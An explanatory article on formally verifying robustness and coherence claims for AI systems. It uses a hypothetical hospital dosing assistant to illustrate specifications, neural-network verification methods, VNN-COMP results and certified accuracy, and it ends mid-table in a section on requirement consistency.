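# Formal verification of robustness and coherence claims for complex AI architectures

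## What does it mean to verify a claim about an AI system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers have applied it to small programs that much else depends on. A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that seL4 took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

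AI systems are harder to verify, because few of them now consist of one program. A system's architecture is its components, the connections between them and the rules by which they exchange information. A typical architecture combines trained neural networks, a language model, ordinary code and a data store. Designers often claim that the whole system is robust, meaning that it behaves acceptably when inputs or conditions change, or coherent, meaning that its parts do not contradict or undermine one another. Before anyone can prove such a claim, someone has to restate it in precise mathematical terms.

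### Two claims about a dosing assistant

A hypothetical hospital dosing assistant has four components. The label reader, a neural network, identifies a drug's name and concentration from a photograph of its vial. The planner, a language model, proposes an injection volume based on the doctor's request. A rule-based checker multiplies that volume by the concentration and blocks the order if the resulting dose exceeds the patient's limit. The other three components read from and write to a shared patient record, which holds the patient's limits, weight and past doses. The designers have published claims that the assistant is "robust to poor label images" and that "its components never contradict one another".

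Nobody can yet prove either claim. "Poor" might mean blurred, torn, printed in another hospital's format, or deliberately altered to make the assistant fail. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight concepts of robustness across 274 papers, including robustness to accidental changes to the input, missing data, a shift to new populations or equipment, and deliberate attack. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. The claim also leaves open what counts as acceptable behaviour. Given an unreadable photograph, the assistant could output the right concentration anyway, or it could refuse and ask for another picture. A designer who counts refusals as successes is making a much weaker claim. Researchers do prove a narrower property of neural networks called local robustness, which means that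 the answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. However, a torn label may be very far from an intact one on any such measure.

The claim about contradiction is even less clear. In the literal sense, the assistant contradicts itself whenever the checker overrules the planner, which the checker is designed to do. The designers presumably mean something else, perhaps that the reader and the record never hold different concentrations for the same vial, that no two of the checker's rules conflict, or that the orders sent out for one patient are compatible. Each of these senses of coherence needs its own definition and proof.

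### The form of a claim that someone can prove

A verified claim has a general form: if the environment satisfies E, then the components C₁ to Cₙ, running together, satisfy the property P. In symbols:

E, C₁ ∥ C₂ ∥ … ∥ Cₙ ⊨ P

The sign ∥ means "runs together and exchanges information with", and ⊨ means "satisfies". Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the same claim as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the whole system. In her example, M is a self-driving car, E is its traffic, roads and pedestrians, and P is a property such as safety. P is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The components in the formula are a formal model, meaning a mathematical description of the system, not the programs running in the hospital.

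A natural first specification for the assistant is that no order leaves it unless v × c ≤ L, where v is the volume, c the concentration and L the patient's limit. However, c could mean either the concentration that the reader outputs or the actual concentration in the vial. Suppose the limit is 5 mg and the vial holds 10 mg per millilitre, but the reader outputs 1 mg per millilitre. The planner asks for 5 ml, the checker computes 5 mg and passes the order, and the patient receives 50 mg. This run satisfies the specification if c is the reader's output, but violates it by a factor of ten if c is the concentration in the vial. If c is the reader's output, engineers could even prove that every run satisfies the specification by examining the checker and confirming that no order can bypass it, without knowing anything about the planner.

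To prove the stronger version, the engineers must show that the reader outputs the true concentration or refuses for every photograph that E admits. E then has to specify which label designs, how much blur and what lighting the photographs can have. A narrower E makes the proof easier but excludes more of the hospital's real photographs.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends this approach. It argues that engineers don't need to formally define what a learned component should do, which is hard for a task like recognising pedestrians. They can instead specify how the entire system should behave, for instance that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object. The dosing case supports this view, since its specification doesn't mention a neural network. But to prove that the system meets the specification, the engineers still have to state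 something precise about the reader.

Wing offers a variant for learned components, D, M ⊨ P, in which D describes the data, including data the model has not yet seen. She points out that P needs to hold only for the kinds of data that the real world produces, not for all conceivable data, so the prover must specify a class of distributions. She concedes that this is circular, because any description of unseen data rests on assumptions much like those that went into building the model. Someone has to check those assumptions by other means, such as statistical tests.

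### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier takes the model of the system, the model of the environment and the property, and tries to determine whether the property holds. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to look for a violation, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. The tool writes the system and the negation of the property as one set of constraints. If a solver finds values that satisfy them all, it has found a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that violates the property. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds. The tool may also run out of time and return "unknown".

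Suppose the assistant's limits can change, and P now requires every order to respect the limit on record when it is released. A counterexample takes three steps, and no component malfunctions in any of them. The checker approves 5 mg against a limit of 5 mg, a doctor sees a new blood test and lowers the limit to 3 mg, and the approved order goes out. The designers could fix this by making the release step compare the dose with the current limit and block other changes to the record until the order is released.

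They could then try to prove an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The condition might be that every order in the "released" list was within the limit when it was released. They would prove this by induction, showing that the condition holds at the start, when the list is empty, and that every step the system can take preserves it. The condition then holds after any number of steps, so they don't have to check the infinitely many possible runs one by one.

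A verification method is sound if everything it declares proved is true of the formal model, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles, given enough time. Dolcetti and colleagues report that complete methods for neural networks give definite answers but scale badly. Incomplete methods often use an approximation that includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot. These methods scale better and miss no violations, but they raise false alarms, so failing to prove robustness this way does not show that the network is fragile. Incompleteness adds effort and leaves some true properties unproved, but an unsound method provides no guarantee, because it may declare a false property proved.

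### From the model to the hospital ward

A proof of the formula above is a mathematical result, and it applies to patients only if three further conditions hold. P must express the claim people understood the designers to be making, the formal model must match the running system, and E must hold whenever the system is used on the ward.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this transfer a formula of its own:

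(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data used at design time, w is the real system, e is its real environment, and u is all four together. If the model and data satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and assumption A holds for u, then the real system in its real environment satisfies the operational guarantee G. Assumption A covers both the match between model and system and the conditions of use. The formula does not cover whether G is what a hospital means by "safe dosing".

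Whether authors state A therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (software coupled to physical machinery). Over half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned modelling. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and authors rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even for systems that contained them. A paper on the dosing assistant that followed this pattern would describe the checker's arithmetic carefully but include almost nothing about the photographs.

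Any of the links can fail while the proof stays correct. Lim and colleagues construct a small software library for which one can prove that a program never crashes when it opens a data stream, reads once and closes it, but a legitimate program that reads twice runs past the end of its memory. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool for proving which language model produced a reply. The tool exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, but its makers do not promise that the three agree, so the formal model may not match the running system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats such limits as the conditions under which formal evidence means anything, rather than as weaknesses, which is fair provided the designers publish them.

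The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish its claim, but that the proof itself does not check. Lim and colleagues describe the trusted base for OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and the company Theorem in which language-model agents write proofs about open-source libraries. The agents write the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a formal proof). The trusted base consists of the statement to be proved, the mathematical models of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker and the machine it runs on. If people trust these parts, they hardly need to look at the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines.

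A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean to check algorithms for machine-learning systems, points out that Lean can check a proof against its statement but can't check whether the statement matches what the field means by it. The same is true in pure mathematics. When two organisations endorsed a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had an agreed statement of the hypothesis to compare with the formal one, but no agreed statement exists for "robust to poor label images". The software that runs beneath a proof can also contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I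 found a bug* reports a memory error in the Lean runtime beneath a verified compression program.

### Proof, testing and statistical guarantees

Published claims often run three kinds of evidence together. Each licenses a different assertion.

| Evidence | What it licenses someone to assert |
|---|---|
| Testing | The system behaved acceptably on these inputs. |
| Statistical guarantee | On inputs drawn like the sample, the error rate is below a stated figure, with a stated confidence. |
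| Proof | In the formal model, nothing that E admits violates P. |

A one-megapixel colour photograph with 256 levels for each of three colours has 256 to the power of three million possible values, so no set of tests can cover a noticeable share of them. Sampling can, however, put a limit on the error rate. If the reader misread each photograph with probability 0.001, the chance of 3,000 correct readings in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 3,000 readings without an error, the designers can assert with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. A hospital that photographs a thousand vials a day could still average nearly one misreading daily.

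The figure also depends on future photographs being drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample. Li and colleagues use this "no distribution shift" condition as their example of an assumption that involves the model, the data, the real system and its environment. A new label printer may be enough to violate the condition, and the stated confidence would then no longer be valid.

A proof has no error rate, so *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) refers to a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *AutoAssumption* argues that the quality of language models' answers depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands, so it can be measured on a benchmark but not proved. An honest case for the dosing assistant would probably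 combine a proof for the checker and the release step, a statistical bound for the reader, and test results for the planner's advice. The proof would not automatically be the most valuable part, because a theorem about photographs the ward never takes is less useful to the hospital than a good sample of the ones it does take.

### Three kinds of architecture

Which part of an AI system is hardest to verify depends on how the parts are connected. In some systems, a neural network reduces a camera image to a few quantities, and a conventionally coded controller acts on them, as when a car brakes for an obstacle. Established verification methods can be applied to the controller, but relating the pixels to the physical world is difficult.

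In other systems, a language model calls tools by producing text, some of which a surrounding program interprets as requests to search, run code or change a database. Nobody can list in advance what the model will write, but designers can enforce rules in the program that carries out the requests, because it is ordinary software. Dolcetti and colleagues single out the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, because it joins very different components and opens new points of attack between them.

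A third kind has several agents that share state. Each may behave well alone, but the order of their actions matters, and two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. The dosing assistant combines all these patterns. Its reader feeds the checker, its planner requests orders, and all its components can access the record.

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues drew up the classic list of five difficulties, mostly with cars in mind: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building computational tools that scale, and designing systems to be correct by construction. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) later organised the field around similar parts, namely a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Some of the difficulties have eased more than others. Proving things about ordinary code now takes much less work. OSS-Verify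 covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Lim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. But that work covered only single-threaded compiled programs, none of which were neural networks.

There has been less progress on composition. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) expressed hope for architectures in which guarantees about components combine into guarantees about the whole. Seshia and colleagues wrote that theories for combining guarantees this way existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for AI-based systems. In 2020, Wing was still asking how a property verified for one component "lifts" to the system. At the end of 2025, Dolcetti and colleagues still complained that researchers mostly verify models and seldom the systems around them.

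## How is a robustness claim stated and proved for a neural network?

The dosing assistant's label reader receives a photograph as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. It computes a score for every possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score. In many trained networks, changes to these numbers too small for a person to see can give a wrong answer the highest score. Local robustness rules this out for images close to one particular photograph.

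### The formula for local robustness

Let x₀ be the photograph, s(x, j) the score of answer j on an input x, and y the answer that the network gives on x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if, for every input x and every answer j other than y,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ s(x, y) > s(x, j)

The bars stand for a distance, which whoever makes the claim must choose. The usual choice, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 2/255, every colour value in the photograph may move by up to two of its 255 brightness steps at once. Another common choice, ℓ2, is straight-line distance, which limits the overall change.

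It is easier to work with a single number, the margin, which is the score of y minus the best score among the other answers:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, j), over all j other than y

The network is locally robust at x₀ exactly when the smallest value of the margin m(x) within distance ε of x₀ is positive. A verifier can prove this without finding the smallest value, by showing that the margin is at least some positive number, such as 0.05, throughout that region. An attack gives upper bounds on the smallest value by searching for inputs with lower and lower margins. If it finds an input whose margin is zero or negative, that input is a counterexample.

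### Intervals and cases

Suppose the label reader had only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and had to choose between 10 mg/ml and 1 mg/ml. Its network has two hidden units, and m is the score for 10 mg/ml minus the score for 1 mg/ml:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when it outputs 0. If both pixels are 0.5, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and m = 0.5, so the reader outputs 10 mg/ml. The claim to prove is that the reader outputs 10 mg/ml whenever each pixel is within 0.1 of 0.5.

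Interval bounds are the simplest method. The verifier starts with the range of each pixel, 0.4 to 0.6, and computes the range of each later quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. This bound is correct, but it is negative, so it does not prove robustness.

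The calculation combines two extremes that cannot occur together. h₁ is 0.8 only when both pixels are 0.4, but h₂ is 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same pixels.

The verifier can keep that fact by splitting the problem into two cases. The unit h₁ is always active here, because its input is at least 0.8. If h₂ is inactive, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If h₂ is active, the margin is

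(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5

which is at least −0.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. Every permitted input falls into one of the two cases, so the margin never drops below 0.1 and the property holds.

Each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

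Linear bound propagation avoids most of the cases by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Write z for the input of h₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. On that range, h₂ never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1, the line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 2(0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.7 ≥ 0.1

In this example the method finds the exact minimum without splitting the problem into cases. In a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the margin, replacing one layer at a time until the expression contains only input pixels. Where it needs a line below a ReLU, it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, so it can search for the slopes that give the highest bound. This search is part of α,β-CROWN, one of thirteen verifiers described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP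 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The lines can also be too loose. If we add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and let the margin be h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5, the true minimum is still 0.1. But when the two pixels are equal, the lines allow h₂ and h₃ to be 0.1 each, although both units output 0. The resulting linear bound on the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, which can be as low as −0.1.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes linear bounds first and splits only if they don't prove the claim. Here it might split on h₂. In the half where x₁ is at least x₂, h₃ is zero and the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The other half is symmetric, so one split completes the proof. On a larger network, the verifier discards each part whose bound is positive and splits the rest again, until no part is left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. The method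 is complete for ReLU networks because once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and the verifier can compute the minimum margin exactly. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting the units.

Other tools enclose the set of possible outputs in a geometric shape. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are polytopes that track how several quantities depend on the same inputs, and NNV and nnenum use star sets, which are more general. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, which can bound many parts at once.

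### Handing the problem to a solver

A verifier can also translate the network into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. In mixed-integer programming, it gives each undecided ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For h₂, whose input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the constraints are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 0.2a, h₂ ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force h₂ to equal z, and if a is 0, they force it to be 0. The solver finds that the smallest margin over the pixels and a is 0.1. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints together give h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.1, which is the same line that linear bound propagation uses. α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

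SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. Here the solver searches for a counterexample, an input with a margin of zero or less. It first assumes that h₂ is active. A counterexample would then need −x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 0.5, but that expression is never below 0.6. The solver records that h₂ cannot be active in any counterexample and tries the inactive case, where x₁ + x₂ would have to be at most 0.5 but is at least 0.8. Both cases fail, so no counterexample exists. In a large network, recording contradictions saves a great deal of work, because one contradiction involving three units rules out every case that contains that combination of states. The verifier NeuralSAT uses this approach, with bounds on the network's outputs in place of exact arithmetic.

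### Why exact verification is NP-complete

No known exact method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and probably none can. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input in a given range that violates a linear condition on its outputs is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a linear program can quickly check a claimed violation, given a list of which units are active. It is at least as hard as every other problem in NP because a network can encode any propositional formula.

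One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, consists of such networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable but may take any value from 0 to 1, and the network has one hidden unit for each clause of the formula and two for each variable. A clause such as "a or not b or c" can become the unit ReLU(b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it is 1 only if every clause is true. The two units for a variable x can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these differences, and the specification requires it to be 0 so that fractional inputs don't count. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is a solution of the formula. A verifier that handled all such networks quickly would therefore solve every satisfiability problem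 quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Even on SAT ReLU, whose formulas have up to 100 variables, four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026. NP-completeness also applies only to methods that must always reach an answer. Linear bound propagation runs in polynomial time because it can end without one.

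Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, another of the benchmarks, takes a network and produces a second one that gives the same output on every input but is harder to verify, because more of its units could be either active or inactive. Designers can make verification easier by training networks that have few such units.

### Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

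Two other methods avoid the cases altogether. Lipschitz certification uses a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change: moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. The network is then robust at x₀ whenever

m(x₀) > L × ε

The quick way to find L is to multiply the limits for each layer. In the original two-pixel network, changing each pixel by d changes the input of each hidden unit by at most 2d, and changing each hidden unit by d changes the margin by at most 3d, so L = 6. The margin at x₀ is 0.5, which is less than 6 × 0.1, so the certificate fails by 0.1, just as the interval bound did. The margin is steepest where both hidden units are active, and there it changes by at most 4d, so L can be lowered to 4. The certificate then succeeds, since 0.5 is greater than 0.4, and it holds for any ε below 0.125.

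Once someone has proved a value of L for the network, certifying a new photograph takes a single run, so the label reader could check every vial as it arrives. But overestimates of the layers' limits multiply with depth. If the limit for each of ten layers is 50% too large, the product is about 58 times too large. Designers therefore build networks whose layers have small limits by construction, which tends to reduce accuracy.

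Randomised smoothing needs nothing from the network except its answers, so it works at any size. The designers wrap the network in a new classifier, g. Given a photograph, g makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let p be the probability that the network answers y on a noisy copy of x₀. If someone moves the photograph by a straight-line distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too, but the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case the probability of y falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. It stays above one half, and g keeps its answer, as long as

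r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 and the network gives the same answer on 1,000 noisy copies of an image. Then, with 99.9% confidence, the probability p of that answer under noise is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 0.6. A change of that size could shift one colour value by more than half its range. Spread evenly over the three million values of a one-megapixel photograph, it would shift each by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

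This guarantee is weaker than a verifier's proof because the designers only estimate p, with a one in a thousand chance of overestimating it. But because they generate the noise themselves, the guarantee does not depend on what future photographs look like, unlike an error rate measured on a sample of photographs. The guarantee also covers only g, so the hospital has no certificate if it runs the bare network because 1,000 runs per vial are too slow.

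### What the verification competition shows

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, which Ladner and colleagues report on. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier either proves the property, returns a counterexample or reaches no result. A correct result earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and no result scores zero. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, then add up the scaled scores. They run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost and limit most benchmarks to about six hours.

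In July 2025, seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools. α,β-CROWN won, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmark results that add up to 2,575 solved instances out of 2,699. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools on 24 benchmarks.

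| Tool | Place in 2025 | Instances solved | Place in 2026 | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 1 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 3 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 4 | 78% |
| NNV | 5 | 41% | 5 | 59% |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 6 | 53% |

The percentages for the two years are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks changed and not every tool entered all of them. NNV's fifth place in 2025 was also fragile, because it depended partly on 190 answers about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, and 19 of these counted as wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences.

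Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the language model Opus 4.8. It gave no incorrect results in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that uses only textbook methods, solved 46% of the instances. It runs a standard attack and then tries linear bounds without any splitting.

Much of the 94% comes from small networks, so it does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Almost a third of the instances from 2026 belong to one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. An instance also counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, proving the property in 1,982 and disproving it in 1,182.

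### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the winner in 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
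| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The winning verifier solved every instance for the largest network, VGG16, but failed to solve almost two in five for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 instances, and some of them let only a single pixel vary, so the result does not show that verifiers can now handle any network with 138 million parameters. Changing one pixel probably leaves most of the network's units firmly active or inactive, so the verifier has few units to split.

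Transformers are instead hard to verify because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials. Straight lines enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The benchmark makes verification easier by using fewer layers and attention heads and a simpler kind of normalisation. But it excludes images that basic linear bounds could certify, so the 62% success rate is for difficult images and would be higher on a random sample.

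In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark cannot confirm it. Its creators removed nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. The competition treats a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

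The traffic-sign networks use weights and activations that take only two values. All 36 of the winner's results for these networks are counterexamples, and no tool has proved robustness for any of the 45 instances. Even tiny networks can be difficult to verify. One benchmark, on the stability of a small flying robot's controller, has a network with 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but no other tool proved any.

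### How many answers can be certified?

The competition tests verifiers on selected problems. A hospital would want to know a network's certified accuracy, which is the share of the hospital's photographs that the network reads correctly and with provable robustness. Certified accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark on this question in 2026, trained six networks specifically to be verifiable and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

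Such training trains the network both to classify the training images correctly and to improve a computed bound on its worst-case behaviour within distance ε of each image. The resulting bounds are tight enough to prove some robustness claims, but the network is usually somewhat less accurate.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
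| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. At a radius of eight brightness steps, a change a person would barely notice, the certified network classifies 57% correctly and the verifier can certify just over a third. A label reader with these figures would be useless, although reading printed text is easier than recognising animals and vehicles in tiny pictures.

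The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At a radius of 2/255, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wide network 60.3%. If every image that timed out were robust, those figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%. The wide network might therefore be more robust but harder to verify. A published certified accuracy is a lower bound that depends on the verifier and its time limit, so two systems' figures are comparable only if their designers used similar tools and time limits.

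### Language models

The assistant's planner is a language model, and the methods in this section barely apply to it. The closest benchmark is safeNLP, which concerns questions put to chatbots, including medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network sorts the embeddings into two classes. To state a robustness property, its designers generate variants of a sentence with the same meaning, by changing characters and words or by having a language model rephrase it, and draw the smallest box around the variants' embeddings. The verifier must show that the small network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

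In 2026 the two best tools settled all 1,080 of these instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Both kinds of result are hard to translate back into language. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers the variants the designers generated, but another phrasing of the same question might fall outside the box. The verified network does not include the language model that computes the embeddings.

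The 2026 benchmarks include no model that generates text, but work on verifying such models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a preprint from that year, *ZonoGPT*, on verifying large GPT models. Size is one obstacle, since language models commonly have billions of parameters and use the same attention mechanism that makes small vision transformers difficult to verify. Another is the number of inputs. If each word in a 20-word request has five acceptable alternatives, the request has about 95 trillion versions, which are separate points with no natural distance between them. It is also unclear what counts as the model's "answer". The planner can propose the same dose in many sentences, so requiring identical output would be too strict.

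Randomised smoothing does not require access to the model's internals, and designers can adapt it to text by deleting or replacing random words instead of adding Gaussian noise. They still need a small set of possible answers to count, such as the proposed volume, and enough compute to run a large model hundreds or thousands of times for each request.

### What a certificate for one input leaves open

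A local robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one photograph. Almost all new photographs will lie outside the neighbourhoods that the designers certified in advance, because two pictures of the same vial differ by far more than two brightness steps. For those photographs, certified accuracy on a test set gives only a statistical guarantee, with a margin of error of about one percentage point if the set has 10,000 images.

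The hospital could instead run the verifier on each new photograph. This may take seconds or many minutes, and it would establish only that the answer is stable. If the label reader reads 10 mg/ml as 1 mg/ml, it may give the same wrong concentration for every slightly altered version of the photograph, and the verifier would then certify that wrong answer as stable. The hospital can't check the answer against a recorded one, as it could with a test image, because it uses the label reader on the ward to read concentrations that nobody has yet recorded.

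This limitation doesn't always apply to networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers describing two aircraft's positions and movements. The specifications cover whole ranges of these numbers, so a proof also applies to untested situations. The cersyve benchmark goes further by requiring guarantees for every state a controller can encounter, where each state has two to six dimensions. The competition's new specification format can also express properties that compare two runs of a network, such as monotonicity. Nobody can write a comparable specification for photographs, because no one has a formula that identifies which arrays of three million numbers show a vial of morphine.

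The ℓ∞ distance is also poorly suited to small shifts in an image. Suppose the camera moves so that black print on a white label shifts by one pixel. Some values along the edge of each letter change from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance between the two photographs is 1. This is the greatest possible distance, so a neighbourhood of that radius contains every photograph. The hospital needs the network to ignore such a shift, but an ε large enough to include it would also require the network to give the same answer for every vial.

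One solution is to describe the change by a few parameters and let those vary. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera movement in indoor scenes. It computes the range of values that each pixel can take as the camera moves, and verification tools must prove robustness over those ranges. The best tools solved 99 of 100 instances in 2026, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which is much less than a nurse's hand moves between two photographs.

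Researchers can train a second network to generate changes that have no simple geometry. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark joins a generator of slanted handwritten digits to a digit classifier and varies the generator's inputs. Six tools solved all 72 instances. The designers of the label reader could try the same approach with glare, creases or torn corners. The proof would cover every damaged label the generator can produce, but someone would still have to show that these include those found on the ward.

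## What can "internal coherence" mean precisely enough to check?

Internal coherence has no single formal definition, unlike local robustness, which has a standard formula. People use the term for at least five things, each with a definition precise enough to check.

| What has to agree | Definition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements with one another | Satisfiable: at least one possible run meets them all | Satisfiability solver |
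| Requirements with whatever happens | Realisable: some system can meet them all whatever the environment does | Realisability checker |
| Interfaces | The receiver accepts every value the sender can send, and both take it to mean the same thing | Type and unit checking, plus human review |
| Shared data | A stated condition holds in every state the data can reach | Induction or model checking |
| Answers | Answers to related questions stand in the relation that logic requires | Proof over several runs, or testing |

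A system that passes one of these checks may fail the others, except that realisable requirements are always satisfiable.

### Requirements that can hold and requirements that a system can guarantee

Suppose the designers of the dosing assistant write down two requirements. If the record lists an allergy to the drug, the assistant gives no dose. If a doctor makes an emergency request, the assistant gives a dose. The assistant can face four situations:

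| Allergy on record | Emergency request | Outputs that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Dose or no dose |
| No | Yes | Dose |
| Yes | No | No dose |
| Yes | Yes | None |

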